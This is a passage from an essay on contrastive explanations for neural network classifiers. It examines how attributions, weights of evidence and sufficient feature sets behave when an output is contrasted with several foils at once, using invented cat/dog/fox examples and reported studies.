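We assume that one of the two outcomes, P or Q, occurred and check whether *X* changes the probability that it was P. The test builds on screening off, a notion central to Hitchcock's *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996). One fact screens off another from an outcome if, once we know the first, the second doesn't change the outcome's probability. A factor is irrelevant to the contrast when "P or Q" screens it off from P.

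For a softmax classifier, the probability of "cat" given "cat or dog" depends only on the difference between the two logits. A feature is therefore relevant to "cat rather than dog" exactly when it changes that difference. It is relevant to "cat rather than dog or fox" exactly when it changes the log-odds of "cat" against "dog or fox".

The answer for the compound foil can differ from the answers for single foils. Two invented pictures illustrate this when we compare the network's probabilities with one feature hidden and with it visible.

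| Picture | Cat | Dog | Fox | Cat, given "cat or dog" | Cat, given "cat or fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drooping ears hidden | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Drooping ears visible | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Collar hidden | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Collar visible | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The drooping ears move probability from fox to dog without changing the probability of cat. They therefore count against cat in the contrast with dog and in favour of cat in the contrast with fox. In the contrast with "dog or fox", the two effects cancel exactly, so a feature that matters in both single contrasts is irrelevant to the merged one.

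Conversely, the collar raises cat's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, so it is relevant to the merged contrast. But it raises dog's probability in the same proportion, so it is irrelevant to "cat rather than dog".

Gijsbers's rule of difficulty implies that an answer to the merged question should also answer "why cat rather than dog?". The rule holds for reasons that exclude foils, but the collar example shows that it doesn't hold for reasons that only change the odds. This exception is consistent with Gijsbers's view, because he does not count giving relevant information as explaining.

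### When the single answers are enough

The ears caused trouble because they had opposite effects on different gaps. If a feature widens at least one gap and narrows none, the merged contrast must also widen. Each foil contributes $e^{-d_i}$ to the sum inside the joint log-odds, and this term shrinks when the gap $d_i$ widens. If at least one term shrinks and none grows, the sum shrinks, so its negative logarithm, the joint log-odds, rises. By the same reasoning, a feature that narrows at least one gap and widens none must narrow the merged contrast.

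We can also work out how far the merged contrast moves. Suppose a feature changes the gap to foil *i* by $\delta_i$, and let $w_i$ be that foil's share of the foils' total probability before the change. Dividing the new sum by the old one gives

$$e^{-\Delta L} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \, e^{-\delta_i}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so the change in the joint log-odds always lies between the smallest and largest changes in the single gaps. A feature that favours cat in the merged contrast must therefore favour it against at least one of the foils.

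In the running example, the short muzzle adds 1 to both gaps, so it adds exactly 1 to the joint log-odds. The collar adds nothing to the gap over dog and 2 to the gap over fox. Without the collar, both gaps would be 1, the two foils would be equally likely, and the joint log-odds would be 0.31. Adding the collar raises the joint log-odds to 0.87, an increase of 0.57 when calculated from the unrounded values. This is less than 1, the average of the collar's two effects, because as cat's lead over fox grows, widening it further does less to reduce the foils' total probability.

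Knowing only whether a feature helps or hurts against each foil is therefore enough to answer the merged question when the direction is the same for every foil. When the directions differ, the answer also depends on the sizes of the changes and on the foils' shares.

### Shifting the odds and being ahead

Hitchcock's test counts any change in the odds as relevant, in either direction. The drooping ears therefore pass the test for "cat rather than dog" even though they raise the odds of dog. Sober argues in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* that relevance is not enough for explanation. He objects that, given "P or Q", a factor changes P's probability exactly when it changes Q's, so the test requires nothing that distinguishes the outcome from its rival.

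Sober also asks why we should assume "P or Q" and nothing weaker. The bank robber Willie Sutton robbed banks rather than candy stores, but we can ask why without supposing that those were his only options. The question presupposes "banks or candy stores", but on the account of presupposition that Sober adopts, it equally presupposes "banks, candy stores or bars", because that follows from the fact that Sutton robbed banks. Sober notes that a factor can be relevant on one of these assumptions and irrelevant on the other, and credits William Roche with finding cases by computer. The ears and the collar are cases of this kind.

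For a softmax classifier, Hitchcock's choice is easier to defend. If we always assumed the full list of labels, a feature would be relevant to every contrast or to none, depending only on whether it changed cat's probability. "Why cat rather than dog?" and "Why cat rather than fox?" would then have the same answer. If we assume "cat or dog" for the first question, the two can have different answers. This assumption has a clear meaning because removing the other labels leaves the odds between cat and dog unchanged.

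Sober's own condition is that a cause explains why P rather than Q only if, given that cause, P is more probable than Q. If we draw a green ball at random from an urn with 20 per cent green balls and 80 per cent red, the contents of the urn explain why the ball was green rather than purple, but not why it was green rather than red. A cause can raise the probability of an outcome and still fail this condition. Suppose we toss a fair coin when we would otherwise have tossed one biased towards tails. Our choice of coin made heads more likely than it would have been, but no more likely than tails, so it doesn't explain why the coin landed heads rather than tails.

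A classifier that always gives its highest-scoring label is deterministic, so given the picture, it was certain to output "cat". The full account of how it works therefore meets this condition for every foil, single or merged. The condition can fail when a language model draws its tokens at random. Suppose it draws the third most probable token out of 100,000. That token was more probable than 99,997 others but less probable than the remaining two, so it was also less probable than "anything else", which includes those two.

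If we extend Sober's condition to a compound foil by adding up the foils' probabilities, it requires the joint log-odds to be above zero. The joint log-odds never exceeds the smallest gap, so a fact that is more probable than all its foils together is also more probable than each one. Gijsbers's rule therefore holds for which outcome is more probable, though not for shifting the odds. Inferring from the single foils to the compound one requires a wider margin, and is safe if every gap is larger than log *m*, where *m* is the number of foils. With two foils, this means the fact is more than twice as probable as each of them.

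### Weight of evidence

A related measure separates what we learn from the picture from how common each label was to begin with. The weight of evidence, an idea that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues trace to Charles Sanders Peirce and that the statistician I. J. Good popularised, is the amount by which a piece of evidence *e* changes the log-odds between two hypotheses *h* and *h′*:

$$\log\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(h' \mid e)} = \log\frac{P(h)}{P(h')} + \log\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid h')}$$

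On the right, the first term is the prior log-odds and the last is the weight of evidence. If a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, its weight of evidence is log 2, or about 0.69, whether flu is common or rare. Good showed that, up to a constant factor, this is the only measure with three properties: it depends only on how probable the evidence is under the hypothesis and under its opposite; it determines the probability after the evidence when combined with the prior probability; and it adds up over successive pieces of evidence if we assess each piece given the earlier ones.

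To compare one hypothesis with a chosen rival, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues assume that one of the two is true, as Hitchcock does. The prior probabilities don't affect the weight when both labels are simple, but they do when the foil is compound. For example, the probability of a short muzzle given "dog or fox" is an average over dogs and foxes that depends on how common each is.

Suppose 60 per cent of the cats in a collection of pictures have a short muzzle, compared with 30 per cent of the dogs and 10 per cent of the foxes. A short muzzle is then twice as likely for a cat as for a dog, and six times as likely as for a fox. For the compound foil "dog or fox", the ratio depends on the proportion of dogs to foxes in the collection.

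| Dogs to foxes | Short muzzles among dogs and foxes together | Ratio, cat to "dog or fox" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 20% | 3 |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 2.4 |
| 1 to 3 | 15% | 4 |

Two people can agree about how often each kind of animal has a short muzzle and still disagree about how strongly a short muzzle supports "cat rather than dog or fox". This can happen if one works at a dogs' home and the other in a wood, because they expect different proportions of dogs and foxes. The two single ratios don't determine the compound one, so this reduction fails the second test. It passes the third once we add the ratio of dogs to foxes. The formula for the change in the joint log-odds is the same calculation, with the foils' prior shares as the weights.

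Merging causes raises a similar difficulty. How much "smoking or chewing tobacco" increases the risk of a disease depends on how many people smoke and how many chew. Hitchcock developed a new theory of causal relevance in response to this problem of disjunctive factors in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*.

Applying the weight of evidence to neural networks takes extra work because it requires the probability of a feature given the label, and an ordinary image classifier estimates the probability of each label given the picture. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose estimating the feature's probability by fitting a second model to the classifier's predictions, but they acknowledge that such estimates are difficult, which limits the method's use on images. The explanation also depends on how good the second model is.

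### Ruling out groups one step at a time

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues want explanations to address every alternative, but they doubt that comparing the predicted class with all the others at once is helpful. Their example is a doctor weighing the evidence for one disease against a hundred thousand others. They suggest eliminating the alternatives in groups. To explain a flu diagnosis, a doctor might first show why the disease is viral rather than bacterial, and then why it is flu rather than another viral disease.

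At each step, the method keeps a set of classes that includes the predicted one and rules out the rest. It reports the prior log-odds between the two sets and the weight of evidence that each feature, or group of features, adds. If the classes have no natural grouping, the method looks for the split that the evidence supports most strongly, with a penalty for uneven splits. The number of steps then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, halving would take about ten steps, instead of 999 single contrasts.

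The steps keep some of the information that merging loses. At each step, we can calculate the probability of the remaining group given the previous one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the predicted class, and so its log-odds against all the other classes jointly. But the steps don't give the gap between the predicted class and each foil, because every group the method rules out is itself a compound foil.

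The drooping ears show both the benefit and the drawback of ruling out the alternatives one at a time. If the explanation rules out fox and then dog, the ears raise the odds of "cat or dog" over fox from 3 to 9, and then lower the odds of cat over dog from 2 to 1.25. The reader now sees two effects that cancelled out in the merged contrast. If the explanation rules out dog first, the ears lower the odds of "cat or fox" over dog from 3 to 1.5, and then raise the odds of cat over fox from 2 to 5. The probabilities are the same in both versions, but whether the ears first raise or first lower the odds depends on which animal the explanation rules out first.

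The first step can also make a feature look like evidence for the wrong label. The ears favour "cat or dog" over fox only because they favour dog, so a reader who stopped there would wrongly take them as a reason to say "cat".

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tried the method with ten people who worked with machine learning. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants used it to examine a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that sorted news articles into six categories. Some questions were about why the model had not predicted a particular group of categories. Seven of the ten participants answered these accurately using the stepwise explanations, and one compared the explanations to a story of how the model reached its prediction.

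Seven of the ten also struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ended up ignoring or misusing them. This is worrying for compound foils, because their weight of evidence depends on the priors. The participants still answered questions in the main study for which priors were relevant, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that they may have used the priors indirectly, for instance through the displayed class probabilities.

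The study was too small for statistical analysis, and the researchers had chosen questions that only stepwise explanations could answer precisely. It therefore gives some evidence that people can follow a chain of merged contrasts, but not that they learn more from it than from a separate answer for each foil. Some of the more experienced participants were wary of letting the software choose the groups. Their concern is reasonable because, as in the example of the ears, the choice of groups can decide whether a feature first appears as evidence for or against the prediction.

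## Explaining several contrasts by scoring input features

In the running example, the effects of the collar and the short muzzle add up, so we could read their contributions off a table. In a real network, the effect of one pixel or word depends on the others, so we need a rule for dividing the credit, called an attribution method. We can apply it to a logit, a gap or the joint log-odds. Several contrasts reduce to single ones if the attributions for the single gaps determine the attribution for the joint log-odds. This is true for gradients, given some extra information, but not for Shapley values.

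### Two rules for dividing the credit

A gradient measures how sensitive a quantity is to each input. If we change one pixel very slightly and leave the rest alone, that pixel's entry in the gradient is the resulting change in the quantity divided by the change in the pixel. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes every entry in one pass from the output back to the input. Some methods multiply each entry by the input's value to get a score called gradient × input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

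Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, set out the version for classifiers. We start with the average prediction over the data, as if we knew nothing about the input. We then reveal the input's features one at a time and record how much the expected prediction changes when we reveal feature *i*. Finally, we repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

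$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(\pi^{<i}\cup\{i\}) - v(\pi^{<i})\Big]$$

Here *d* is the number of features, $\pi$ runs over all orders of the features, $\pi^{<i}$ is the set of features that come before *i* in $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the quantity when we know only the features in *S*. With two features there are two orders, so a feature's Shapley value is the average of its effects when it comes first and when it comes second.

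The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency means that the features' scores add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one. Symmetry means that two features that always have the same effect get the same score. Linearity means that a feature's score for a weighted sum of two quantities is the same weighted sum of its scores for each quantity. Gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients are also linear.

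### 999 contrasts in place of 499,500

Linearity means that the attribution of a gap is the difference between two logit attributions. Writing $\phi(z)$ for the list of scores that a method gives for quantity *z*, we have

$$\phi(z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}}) = \phi(z_{\text{cat}}) - \phi(z_{\text{dog}})$$

It follows that we can compute a contrast between two foils from their contrasts with the fact:

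$$\phi(z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{fox}}) = \phi(z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{fox}}) - \phi(z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}})$$

In the running example, the collar scores 2 against fox and 0 against dog, so it contributes 2 to dog's lead over fox. The muzzle scores 1 against both, so it contributes nothing to that lead. With *K* labels, subtracting scores in this way lets the *K* − 1 contrasts with the fact determine all *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise contrasts. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 999 attributions are enough to determine all 499,500. The reduction works here without further information, so it passes the second test.

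We can't recover the attribution of any single logit from these 999 attributions, because adding the same scores to all 1,000 logit attributions leaves every difference unchanged. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang argue that we don't need the lost information. Suppose that in a linear classifier we raise one feature's weight by the same amount for every label. All the logits change by the same amount, so the probabilities and the contrasts stay the same, even though the feature's score for each label changes.

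This freedom is a problem when researchers use heat maps in training, for example to make a network rely on an object and not its background. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out that maps for single logits can change a great deal while the predictions stay identical, so a network could satisfy a penalty on its maps without changing how it chooses between labels. The paper instead uses maps that compare one class with another, which removes this freedom.

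Linearity also lets us separate a concept's effect on the target's logit from its effect on the foil's. Visser and colleagues did this by applying integrated gradients to the gap between two classes, and found that several concepts raised the logits of both the beagle and the foxhound. To check the scores, they deleted the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of ImageNet classes. This moved the gap further in the predicted direction than deleting two random concepts did. For concepts that favoured the foil in particular, it also had more effect than deleting the concepts most important to the target class alone.

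The *K* − 1 result requires every contrast to use the same features and the same baseline. Visser and colleagues used the same ten concepts to contrast beagle with each rival, so subtracting one list of scores from the other would give the scores for foxhound over ridgeback. If they had extracted new concepts for each rival, the two lists would score different concepts and could not be subtracted this way.

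The method must also be linear in the gap, and some popular ones aren't. Yin and Neubig (2022) tested one of these, the contrastive gradient norm, alongside two linear methods in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries for that word. Suppose the list has only two numbers, and a word's gradient is (1, 0) for both the actual output and the foil. Both norms are 1, and the norm of the difference is 0. If the foil's gradient is (0, 1) instead, both norms are still 1, but the norm of the difference is 2. We therefore can't compute the contrast from the two separate norms.

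Other methods look contrastive but don't explain the gap itself. Prabhushankar and colleagues explain why a network output P rather than Q by backpropagating the cross-entropy loss that would train it to output Q. This loss is the negative logarithm of Q's probability, and its gradient is the sum of every label's contrast with Q, weighted by that label's probability. For "why cat rather than dog?" in the running example, the result is 0.71 times the contrast of cat with dog plus 0.04 times the contrast of fox with dog. This hardly differs from the single contrast of P with Q when P's probability is close to 1, but when several labels are plausible, the explanation for two of them also depends on the others.

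Some methods deliberately take the other labels into account. In *CDeepEx*, Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues look for the image closest to the original at which the fact and the foil are equally probable and every other label is less probable than both. Without the condition on the other labels, the search can end at an image that the network would give a third label, as in the long muzzle example. Using handwritten digits, they compared their method with subtracting the foil's heat map from the fact's. They tried 400 weights on the foil's map and averaged the combinations that shifted the probabilities in the right direction. Judging by eye, they found these maps less informative than their own. With a method that is linear in the logits, the only correct weight for explaining the gap between the fact's logit and the foil's is 1, so this result counts against the particular methods they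 adapted more than against subtraction itself.

### The joint gradient is a weighted average

We can now turn to the joint reading. The joint log-odds is the negative logarithm of the sum of the terms $e^{-d_i}$, one for each foil. Its gradient is minus the gradient of the sum, divided by the sum. Each term contributes $-e^{-d_i}\nabla d_i$ to the gradient of the sum, and the two minus signs cancel, which gives

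$$\nabla L = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \, \nabla d_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}$$

The weight $w_i$ is foil *i*'s share of the foils' total probability. The joint gradient is therefore an average of the single-contrast gradients, weighted toward the more probable foils.

With gaps of 1 and 3, dog has a weight of 0.88 and fox 0.12. Suppose a feature scores +2 against dog and −3 against fox. Its joint score is 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 3, or +1.40, so the feature favours cat over the two foils together. With equal weights, the score would be −0.5, and the feature would seem to count against cat.

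We can compute the joint gradient from the single-contrast gradients and the foils' shares alone, so the reduction passes the third test with little added. It also passes the second test if the scores against each foil add up to the gap, as they do in the running example, because we can then add up the scores to get the gaps and calculate the shares from them.

The formula is equivalent to a method from *Why Not Other Classes?*, where Wang and Wang compare three ways of subtracting the other classes' attributions from the target's. The mean contrast subtracts their plain average, the maximum contrast subtracts only the runner-up's, and the weighted contrast subtracts an average weighted by the foils' shares. They prove that, for gradients, the weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the target's probability instead of its logit. With all the other labels as foils, we can see this from

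$$\nabla p = p\,(1-p)\,\nabla L$$

For a given picture, $p(1-p)$ is the same for every pixel (about 0.21 in the running example), so the two heat maps differ only in scale. A single backward pass from the probability therefore gives the joint answer for all 999 foils.

Wang and Wang complain that researchers often don't say whether they are explaining a logit or a probability. They note that popular software applies methods designed for probabilities to logits, because image classifiers usually come without the softmax step. Two people can therefore use the same method on the same picture but answer different questions, one "why cat?" and the other "why cat rather than anything else?".

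Wang and Wang compared the contrasts on nine networks by slightly changing each pixel of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in the direction that an attribution indicated. The ordinary gradient raised the target's logit without a matching rise in its probability or in the network's accuracy. The weighted contrast raised probability and accuracy the most. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, in which the weighted and maximum contrasts raised probability and accuracy, while the ordinary gradient and the mean contrast raised the logit. They first had to correct errors in the original equations, and they learned from Wang and Wang that the original experiment had allowed pixel changes of up to three times the published limit.

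It makes sense that the maximum contrast succeeds, because when the runner-up holds most of the foils' probability, its weight is close to 1 and the maximum contrast nearly equals the weighted contrast. The mean contrast fails because it weights every class equally, however improbable, and the attributions of hundreds of irrelevant classes largely cancel out, leaving almost the ordinary explanation.

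The weighted contrast should matter most when there are three or more plausible labels. Wang and Wang show heat maps for four such bird pictures. With the maximum contrast, the maps for the two most probable species are exact opposites, because each species is the other's strongest competitor, and neither map takes the third species into account. In one picture, the bird's head supports both the most probable species, the groove-billed ani, and the third, the shiny cowbird. Only the weighted contrast shows that the head supports the cowbird more.

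The blurring test described earlier provides less evidence about using several foils. In Wang and Wang's original version with bird pictures, ordinary GradCAM maps for the second most probable species raised its share of the top two's combined probability from 0.290 to 0.406, and weighted maps raised it to 0.776. The difference is large, but the measure ignores every species outside the top two, so it shows the advantage of contrasting at all. The evidence for the added value of a third foil comes from the four pictures and similar ones in the reproduction.

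The joint log-odds also appears in data attribution, which scores training examples instead of input features. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes a method by Park and colleagues that compares the correct class with all the others through the ratio $p/(1-p)$. The paper writes the training loss as $\log(1 + e^{-f})$, where *f* is the quantity explained. This works only if *f* is the logarithm of the ratio, which makes it the joint log-odds against "anything else". A training example's score therefore measures how much it helped the correct class against all the other classes together, but not against each one separately.

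### Shapley values don't combine in the same way

Shapley values are linear, so the *K* − 1 result applies to them. But the joint log-odds is not a weighted sum of the gaps with fixed weights, because the foils' shares change each time we reveal a feature. The Shapley values for the single gaps are already averaged over the stages of revealing features, so we generally can't combine them to get the Shapley values for the joint log-odds.

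Two invented models, each with two features, show that the information is lost. The table gives the gaps when a model is given neither feature, only one, or both.

| Model and quantity | Neither | Feature 1 only | Feature 2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gap over dog | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A, gap over fox | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A, joint log-odds | −0.69 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 1.87 |
| B, gap over dog | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
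| B, gap over fox | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B, joint log-odds | −0.69 | −0.01 | 0.69 | 1.87 |

In model A, feature 1 adds 4 to the gap over dog whether it comes first or second, and feature 2 adds nothing. In model B, feature 1 adds 5 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, which also averages to 4. Feature 2 adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, which averages to 0. Both models therefore have Shapley values of (4, 0) for the gap over dog and (0, 2) for the gap over fox.

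The joint values differ between the models. In model A, feature 1 raises the joint log-odds by 0.67 if it comes first and by 2.00 if it comes second, which averages to about 1.34. Feature 2 averages about 1.23. In model B, the averages are about 0.94 for feature 1 and 1.63 for feature 2. Feature 1 is therefore more important in model A and feature 2 in model B, even though every single-contrast answer is the same in both models.

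The reduction therefore fails the second test. Including the sizes of the gaps, which was enough for gradients, doesn't help here because both models start with gaps of 0 and end with gaps of 4 and 2. We would also need the gaps at the intermediate stages. With *d* features there are $2^d$ sets of known features, and anyone with the gaps for all of them can compute the joint Shapley values directly, without the single ones. Passing the third test with this much information would be meaningless.

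A feature's scores on the single contrasts can even have the opposite sign to its score on the merged contrast. Suppose the gap over dog is 0 with neither feature, 3 with only feature 1, 2 with only feature 2 and 1 with both, and the gap over fox in the same four cases is 0, −1, 2 and 5. Feature 1 then has a Shapley value of +1 against dog and +1 against fox, but about −0.33 against the two together. Whether it is added before or after feature 2, feature 1 widens one gap and narrows the other, and the joint log-odds falls because the foil whose gap narrows then dominates. The rule that a feature which widens every gap also widens the merged contrast still holds, because it applies to one change at a time and feature 1 never widens both gaps at once.

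The single Shapley values are enough if the features' effects on the gaps are additive and we know the starting gaps, since we can then reconstruct every stage. In the running example, with all logits starting at 0, the joint Shapley values are 1 for the muzzle and 0.57 for the collar. Gradient × input also gives 1 for the muzzle, but only 0.24 for the collar. The collar's scores differ because the gradient measures the effect of a small change to the picture as it is, when fox is already far behind, whereas the Shapley value also covers the stage at which fox was as likely as cat.

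Integrated gradients has the same difficulty as Shapley values, because the foils' shares change along the path from the baseline. Wang and Wang extend their weighted contrast to this method by noting that, in certain networks, integrated gradients gives the same result as gradient × input. In those networks, this is true of the logits but not of the probability or the joint log-odds. In the running example, integrated gradients of the joint log-odds would give the collar 0.57, not 0.24.

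### One vector for all the pairs

Noé and colleagues explain the whole set of probabilities at once, rather than one number at a time. They describe the probabilities of *K* labels by *K* − 1 coordinates, each based on the logarithm of a ratio, and compute Shapley values in these coordinates. Each feature gets a vector, called a Shapley composition, and the vectors add up to the change from the average prediction to the actual one. Noé and colleagues prove that this is the only way to extend the three Shapley properties to sets of probabilities with this log-ratio geometry.

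For three labels, one coordinate compares the first two and the other compares the third with both. Leaving out constant factors, they are

$$a = \log p_1 - \log p_2, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log p_1 + \log p_2\right) - \log p_3$$

Every gap is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, so we can compute its attribution from these coordinates. A Shapley composition therefore explains every pairwise contrast with *K* − 1 numbers per feature. In an example with three species of iris, petal length pushed the prediction towards *versicolor* and had almost no effect on the weight of *virginica*. Separate explanations for each species would spread this information over three charts.

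The second coordinate compares the third label with the geometric mean of the other two, whereas a contrast with a compound foil uses their sum. Because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, comparing cat with dog and fox in this way gives cat's average lead. In the running example, that lead is 2, while the joint log-odds is 0.87. Up to a constant factor, the coordinate is the mean contrast with equal weights. The feature that scored +2 against dog and −3 against fox would again count against cat.

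This choice makes the reduction work, since an average with fixed weights is linear. The drawback is that an improbable foil counts as much as a close rival. The compositions are also the same for models A and B above, although the features differ in how much they help cat against "dog or fox". Noé and colleagues describe their examples as proofs of concept. Their estimation procedure assumes that the features are independent and needs more computation as the number of features grows, which makes it hard to apply to the pixels of an image.

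### Keeping only what separates the labels

In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) start from the network's internal representation, the list of numbers **h** that a classifier computes from the input just before its last layer. The last layer has a list of weights for each label, and it computes the label's logit by multiplying each number in **h** by the matching weight and adding the products. The gap between the fact's logit and the foil's therefore depends on **h** only through one direction, **u**, which is the fact's weights minus the foil's. Jacovi and colleagues project **h** onto **u**, which keeps the gap exactly and discards the rest of **h**.

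They considered only one foil at a time, and suggested that future work on several foils might project onto a larger space. For example, if **h** is (1, 2), the direction for dog is (1, 0) and the direction for fox is (1, 1), the gaps are 1 and 3, as before. The projections are (1, 0) for dog and (1.5, 1.5) for fox. Adding them gives (2.5, 1.5), which has gaps of 2.5 and 4 instead of 1 and 3. But only one point in the plane, (1, 2), has both projections, and we can find it by solving two linear equations. The single projections therefore determine the joint one, so this reduction passes the second test. The joint projection preserves the gaps to both foils, so it also preserves the joint log-odds.

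A projection alone doesn't show which words or pixels mattered. To find out, Jacovi and colleagues hide a feature and measure the change in the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil, which is the quantity in Hitchcock's test. In one experiment, they hid names and pronouns from a language model that had learned to identify professions from short biographies. When the model had answered "paralegal", this lowered that label's share against "attorney" by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 1.2 against "accountant" and 0.03 against "surgeon". In the data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys were men. The model therefore used gender to separate two similar professions, but hardly used it to separate dissimilar ones.

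The direction of the effect also varied. When the model answered "physician", names and pronouns on average supported that answer over "professor" but counted against it in the contrast with "nurse". Both effects were below one percentage point, but they show that trained networks can use features that, like the drooping ears, have opposite effects on different foils. Whether names and pronouns support "physician" against both professions together depends on how probable each of the two is for a given biography.

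### Sorting the foils by their answers

Language models have the most foils, and many of their possible answers are nearly identical. In Yin and Neubig's first example, GPT-2, an early language model, continued the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input gave most of the credit to the last word, "from". For the choice of "barking" over "crying", the important word was "dog", and for "barking" over "walking" it was "stop".

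Yin and Neubig tested whether such explanations help people predict what the model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had found more likely. Without an explanation, they were right 61.4 per cent of the time. Gradient × input raised this to 64.0 per cent, and its contrastive version to 65.6. With explanations based on erasing words, the figures were 63.1 and 64.6. Yin and Neubig collected 4,000 answers and report that the advantage of the contrastive versions is statistically significant, but it is only about one and a half percentage points. The students always chose between two words, so the study did not test questions with several foils.

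Their second experiment does bear on such questions. They took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as facts and the 10,000 most frequent vocabulary items as foils. For each fact and foil, they computed contrastive attributions over 500 sentences, joined them into one vector, and grouped the foils whose vectors were similar. Many groups matched a grammatical distinction. With "he" as the fact, one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other forms of the female pronoun. With "man", inanimate nouns such as "fruit", "ship" and "glass" formed a group.

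These groups make joint questions easier for linear methods such as gradient × input. If all the foils in a group had the same attribution, any weighted average of them would equal that attribution, whatever the weights. One answer could then serve for each foil in the group and for the group as a compound foil. In practice the attributions are only similar, and only across 500 sentences taken together rather than in each one, so the shared answer is an approximation. The weights still matter when a question combines foils from different groups.

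Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) use groups of labels to explain all of an image classifier's leading labels in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*. They find the groups by running the classifier on its training images and noting which labels often appear together among the most probable ones. Grouped labels may name things that look alike, such as hare and wood rabbit, or objects that often appear in the same picture, such as a computer keyboard and a mouse. Screwdriver and syringe are also grouped together, though they are far apart in meaning.

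The method first makes a heat map for each group against the others, and then one for each label against the rest of its group. It treats a group as a single label whose probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. In one picture with several instruments, the network gave cello a probability of 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036, violin 0.021 and electric guitar 0.008. The first step locates the cello and violin group on the right of the picture and the other three labels on the left. The second step highlights the bottom of the instrument's body as the reason the network favored cello over violin.

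The weighted-average formula shows why a single joint contrast would work badly here. Acoustic guitar gets about half of the probability that doesn't go to cello, and violin only 13 per cent. The joint gradient would therefore mostly explain why the network named the object on the right rather than the one on the left, and would barely reflect the difference between a cello and a violin. Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions, and the two steps keep them separate, as the stepwise explanations of a diagnosis do.

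Xie and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 ImageNet pictures by deleting the highlighted pixels and checking whether the label lost probability to its rivals. The two-step maps did better than separate maps for each label and better than maps that contrasted each label with all the others at once. But the test favours the two-step method because it counted only the other labels in the same group as rivals. The second step is designed to explain exactly that contrast, whereas the one-step maps are meant for a broader question.

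They also ran a study with 60 postgraduates taking a machine learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates. Participants saw heat maps for two easily confused labels and had to match each map to its label. Each person saw only one kind of map.

| Kind of heat map | Accuracy, postgraduates | Accuracy, undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate map for each label | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One-step contrast | 0.57 | 0.51 |
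| Two-step contrast | 0.83 | 0.75 |

With two maps and two labels, guessing would succeed half the time, so the separate maps did not help in telling the labels apart. This is strong evidence for contrasting, but weaker evidence for grouping the foils. The one-step maps in the study came from an older method that multiplies two maps instead of subtracting them. That method had done worse than one-step subtraction in the deletion test. Xie and colleagues left out one-step subtraction partly because it gives the same maps as their own method when all the leading labels belong to one group. The gain over the one-step maps may therefore come more from subtraction than from grouping.

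## Explaining several contrasts by smallest sets of features

We can also explain an output by naming a few features that guarantee it, without scoring them. As long as those features keep their values, the network will not output the foil, whatever we do to the rest of the input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to find such sets with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a list of conditions. Their approach works for any model we can express as such conditions, including a neural network.

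Answers of this kind combine easily across foils until we ask for the shortest one.

### Excluding a foil and bringing one about

Let $v$ be the input, $\kappa(x)$ the label that the network gives to an input $x$, and $Q$ a set of one or more foils. A set of features $S$ is sufficient against $Q$ if

$$\kappa(x) \notin Q \ \text{ for every } x \text{ that agrees with } v \text{ on } S$$

A set of features $C$ is a change set for $Q$ if

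$$\kappa(x) \in Q \ \text{ for some } x \text{ that agrees with } v \text{ outside } C$$

Fixing the features in a sufficient set rules out the foils, and changing the features in a change set can produce one of them. A set $S$ is sufficient exactly when the features outside $S$ are not a change set.

As with Schaffer's rules for ruling out suspects, a set excludes all the foils exactly when it excludes each of them, because any input that gets a label in $Q$ gets one particular foil. For the same reason, a set can bring about some foil exactly when it can bring about at least one particular foil.

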